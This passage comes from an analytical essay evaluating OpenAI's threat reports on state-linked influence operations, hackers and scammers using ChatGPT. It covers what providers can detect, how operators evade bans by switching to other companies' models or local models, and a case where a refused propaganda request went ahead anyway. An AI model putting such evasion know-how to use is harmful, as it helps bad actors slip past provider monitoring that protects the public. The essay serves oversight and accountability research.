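OpenAI has also concluded from the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed that those that get into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the Breakout Scale makes it partly true by definition, because an operation that gets a few articles into the mainstream press reaches Category 4 however few people read them. One Fish Food tweet got 150,000 views, but the operation only reached the top of Category 3 because no mainstream outlet amplified it. Trolling Stone rated higher because it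 appeared on some regional news sites, though it may well have reached fewer people.

A high category or a large view count doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Johnson noted that many of the Bogus Bylines articles drew few comments or reactions. Readers who didn't respond may have believed the articles, forgotten them or stopped after the headline. The far-right Polish politician who responded to the Bandera story might have welcomed an excuse to say something about Bandera's admirers without the story having changed any opinion. OpenAI's evidence can establish that the story travelled from Lima to Poland, but measuring persuasion would require asking people what they thought before and after they saw it.

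Judging an operation by its audience can also understate its effect, because some operations do not need to persuade many people. The fake audio in La Paz made a government spend time denying a rumour during protests. High Five was trying to fill comment sections, which it could do even if nobody liked its comments.

Harassment is the clearest case of propaganda that can do harm without a real audience. The video about Baloch could hurt her even if most of its viewers were fake, and 199 shocked comments might look to her like public disgrace. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who claimed that such campaigns had led dissidents to post less or give up entirely. OpenAI could not verify all of the user's claims, but wrote that they "should not be taken lightly". The Breakout Scale has no category for campaigns that silence their target without reaching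 anyone else.

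## What AI companies can see, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI learned about that harassment because the user asked ChatGPT to polish internal status reports on it. A social media company can see fake accounts attacking a dissident, but it would not normally see such reports. Nimmo and Flossman argued that this kind of access makes an AI company's view valuable.

### Between the email account and the finished post

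Nimmo and Flossman base their argument on the order of steps in a covert operation. The operators first get internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, and later release something, such as a tweet, an article or a piece of malware. OpenAI most often saw threat actors using its models between these two stages. Upstream providers may know that somebody opened an email account, and downstream providers see what is released. The AI company can see the drafts, the instructions behind them and the code that doesn't work yet.

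The benefit of seeing users' requests is clearest with hackers. When STORM-0817 asked for help with its unfinished Android spyware, investigators learned from the code it pasted in what the spyware could steal, how its server worked and which web domain the group was using for tests. OpenAI could share that domain before the spyware was fully operational. CyberAv3ngers' questions also revealed an interest in file-transfer and internet phone software, whereas earlier public reporting had focused on industrial controllers.

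With propaganda, the AI company can sometimes connect operations that look separate from outside. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of websites belonging to the Iranian operation STORM-2035. Using Microsoft's report, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts writing articles for five websites, some posing as American progressives and some as conservatives. The same people were writing comments for more than a dozen personas on X and for an Instagram persona who claimed to support Scottish independence. OpenAI passed this on, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account had links to an Iranian campaign from 2021 that had targeted users in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected that campaign to STORM-2035 before. This is probably the best example in the series of what an AI company can see, though the finding also depended on Microsoft and Meta.

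A2Z is OpenAI's best evidence that an AI company can also stop an operation. The network originated in the United States and mostly praised Azerbaijan. It used OpenAI's models to write biographies for its fake personas, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. OpenAI found around 150 of its accounts on X and Facebook. After OpenAI cut off its access in early June 2024, those accounts stopped posting throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. OpenAI concluded that relying on AI at so many stages had made the operation unusually easy to disrupt. That is plausible, but OpenAI had also shared information with other companies, so the ban may not be the only reason the accounts stopped.

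### When operators go elsewhere

If every operation depended on one company's models as heavily as A2Z did, that company would be a chokepoint, able to see and stop many operations. But some of A2Z's accounts started posting again in late August, and a few of the new posts looked AI-generated, though OpenAI's models had not produced them. In October 2025 OpenAI linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year, which means the actor had found another AI company to use. OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic had published its findings, which is a decent argument for publishing them.

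Other groups never relied on a single model. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI gave the name "Peer Review" to the people promoting the surveillance tool. They used ChatGPT to debug the tool, but it ran on other companies' models, so they would still have it after losing access to ChatGPT. The user behind No Bell asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Stop News did something similar for videos, but OpenAI couldn't tell which video model it had used.

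The "cyber special operations" case fits the idea of a chokepoint least well. In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, alongside memes that its models had apparently not made.

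The user's reports described hundreds of operators and experiments with Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on local machines. An AI company cannot monitor people who run a model on their own computers, so the refusal didn't prevent the campaign. OpenAI found out that it had gone ahead because the user asked for help with editing, which gave the company a very good view of an operation it had little power to stop.

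AI companies may also need outsiders to tell them where to look. OpenAI detected all three hacking groups in the October 2024 report after outside tips, and its investigation of No Bell began with a lead from Meta. Nimmo and Flossman made a fairly modest argument, which holds up well. They wrote that AI companies' insights could strengthen the defences of the wider internet "but cannot replace them".

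### The misuse nobody finds

An AI company chooses what to tell the public about the prompts it reads, and it can report only the misuse it has detected. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raised this problem after OpenAI published its first propaganda report in May 2024. He told Nover, in *Generative influence*, that people should not "over-index" on the report because nobody knew which operations were still undiscovered.

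TechLetters goes further in *AI propaganda factories*, arguing that services like ChatGPT are a poor choice for serious operators because the provider can detect them and shut them down. It predicts that the important activity will move to small models on private machines and never appear in a threat report. The Chinese status reports fit this prediction. But Russian and Iranian operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026, after two years of bans, so the move is far from complete.

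The missing cases affect some findings more than others. Hackers do best when nobody notices them, so the reports are likely to miss the best ones. Suppose OpenAI catches half of all clumsy groups but only one in twenty skilled ones. If there were equal numbers of each, its reports would contain ten clumsy groups for every skilled one, and hackers in general would look mediocre. These rates are invented. Nobody outside OpenAI can supply the real ones, and OpenAI may not know them either.

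Propaganda is different because it can't reach an audience in secret. Journalists and researchers, who give OpenAI many of its leads, are more likely to notice a campaign that millions of people see. Undetected cases therefore weaken the finding about hackers more than the finding about audiences. Articles under invented bylines may be an exception, since editors won't report them if they don't suspect anything.

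### A sample without totals

OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't publish everything it finds. In October 2025, it described its section on Chinese government users as "a limited snapshot" based on a selection of cases. But its reports don't say how many investigations they draw on or how OpenAI chose the cases. Readers who generalise from the published cases therefore risk selection bias, because those cases may not be representative.

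Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's estimate of up to three scam checks for every use by a scammer, because OpenAI gave no method, time period or definition of a "use". Scam checks are also easier to count than uses by scammers. Someone who pastes in a suspicious text message and asks if it is a scam makes their purpose clear, but a scammer who wants a message translated into Indonesian looks like any other customer. If OpenAI misses some scammers, the true ratio of checks to scammer uses is lower than its estimate.

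The estimate also leaves room for a lot of misuse. In the same report, OpenAI wrote that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month". If that means two million, and both figures count the same kind of use, a ratio of three to one would mean that scammers were using ChatGPT more than 600,000 times a month. A lower ratio would mean more. The report describes only a handful of scam networks. OpenAI may still be right that the good uses outnumber the bad ones, but the estimate shouldn't carry much weight until OpenAI explains the calculation.

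### Prompts that only the company can read

Outsiders can check parts of the reports. OpenAI published STORM-0817's test domain and server layout, and four Stop News websites. French investigators later corrected OpenAI's account of Stop News, and Volexity was independently tracking one of the hacking groups in the reports. Some of the Chinese user's claims also matched public evidence. For example, the user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a campaign in 2023.

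Those named in a report can also respond. The International Burke Institute, which Russian accounts had promoted, published a heated statement disputing Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's findings. However, CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* points out that the institute did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners, which anyone could check without seeing any prompts.

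Readers can catch even small mistakes when the facts are public. The October 2024 report dates Meta's action against the Iranian campaign in Scotland to 2021 in one place and to December 2022 in another. The Meta report that OpenAI links to is from December 2021, so 2021 is correct. If OpenAI made a similar mistake about what a hacker had typed, readers could not catch it.

This matters most for the conclusions about how much AI helped. Outside evidence can confirm that an operation existed and who was probably behind it, but "no novel capability" is a judgement about the help the model gave. OpenAI's tables of hacking requests describe each request in about a line and leave out the answers, so a reader can see that SweetSpecter asked for help breaking into a car manufacturer's systems but not how useful the reply was. Security researchers made a similar complaint about Anthropic's 2025 report.

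AI companies have good reasons not to publish every prompt, since some contain victims' names and others might teach people how to write malware. Neither risk justifies denying access to a few trusted outsiders.

### A publisher with interests

OpenAI benefits from looking vigilant and from finding that misuse of its product does little harm. Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Nover that he was glad OpenAI was acting against propagandists. But he found it "amusing" that the company and its chief executive publicly worried about election misuse while rapidly building the technology behind it. His complaint about OpenAI's conduct is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong.

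OpenAI had a much more direct conflict of interest in June 2026. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two sets of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One set, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and produced comments and cartoons blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. The other set, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

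OpenAI needs data centres, and many Americans don't want them nearby. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. The article called the timing of OpenAI's report "convenient for OpenAI", because describing the opposition as partly foreign helps the company argue for building more data centres.

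Some politicians and investors were already making that argument. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had blamed "foreign-sourced dark money", and Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre in Utah, had accused two small local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found that one of the organisations had taken in about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in other years. On the day OpenAI published its findings, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China cited them in a statement, *Moolenaar* (2026), and promised more investigation of Chinese influence in the debate. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (2026), Nickel, Khorram and Wendler expected the findings to fuel claims of foreign meddling.

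In OpenAI's defence, its findings gave these people little support, and a company that wanted to discredit its critics could easily have been less careful. OpenAI put the activity in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale. Nimmo told reporters that the debate had existed before the Chinese accounts joined it and that there was no sign they had succeeded. Independent researchers reached similar conclusions. Darren Linvill's team at Clemson had found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort, and the analysis firm Graphika told WIRED, for its article *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, that Americans were leading the online opposition.

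The choice of subject is harder to defend. OpenAI devoted a whole report to two operations that almost nobody saw, but in October 2024 it gave only about three pages to a Category 1 operation against Navalny's allies. OpenAI said the two campaigns mattered because they showed Chinese operators testing messages against AI infrastructure, which it called a foundation of American technological leadership. That may be true, but OpenAI would give the same reason if it were choosing cases to suit its lobbying.

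The report is also difficult to check because it contains screenshots and hashtags but no list of accounts. OpenAI wrote that material from Data Center Bandwagon had appeared "across multiple social media platforms", but the rating it gave describes activity on a single platform. An outsider with the account names could work out which is right.

In one case, OpenAI was judging an accusation against itself. A group of X accounts claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, and OpenAI called the claims "entirely false". It linked these accounts to Tech and Tariffs because they had reposted that group's material and accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. X had independently suspended the accounts, which supports the view that they were fake. The report offers no evidence on whether any data had leaked, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's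 denial.

The wider series includes plenty of details that a publicity department would probably have left out. Some workers in the Date Bait scam told ChatGPT that they were scammers, and one gave "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice. In the False Witness scam, OpenAI's models produced a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. OpenAI has also exposed operations from the United States and Israel, as well as from America's rivals. These disclosures make it hard to believe that OpenAI simply hides embarrassing cases, but outsiders can't tell how many it has left out.

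### Letting outsiders in

Within days of the first propaganda report, Goldstein and DiResta (2024), in *Propagandists are using AI too*, praised OpenAI for assessing impact so prominently, but they wanted it to share more data with researchers instead of only summaries and selected examples. Social media companies had already shared such data. Before Elon Musk bought it, Twitter regularly released collections of posts from state-linked accounts, some to the general public. Meta gave outside partners data on networks before removing those networks, and later set up an archive of removed material for researchers.

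Posts are easier to share than prompts because they were already public. For prompts, a closer precedent is a review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger of Claude models automating research and development, with access to material that Anthropic had not made public. METR published its opinion and an appendix on how it had carried out the review. The review covered what models might do rather than what customers had done with them, but a similar arrangement could work for threat reports.

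OpenAI has attached no such review to the threat reports described here. A reviewer who could read a random sample of its cases, including unpublished ones, could check whether the published cases were typical and whether the answers hackers received were available elsewhere. The reviewer could also ask how OpenAI arrived at its scam estimate, but would still need help from others to find operators who had moved to another company's model or to one running on their own machines.
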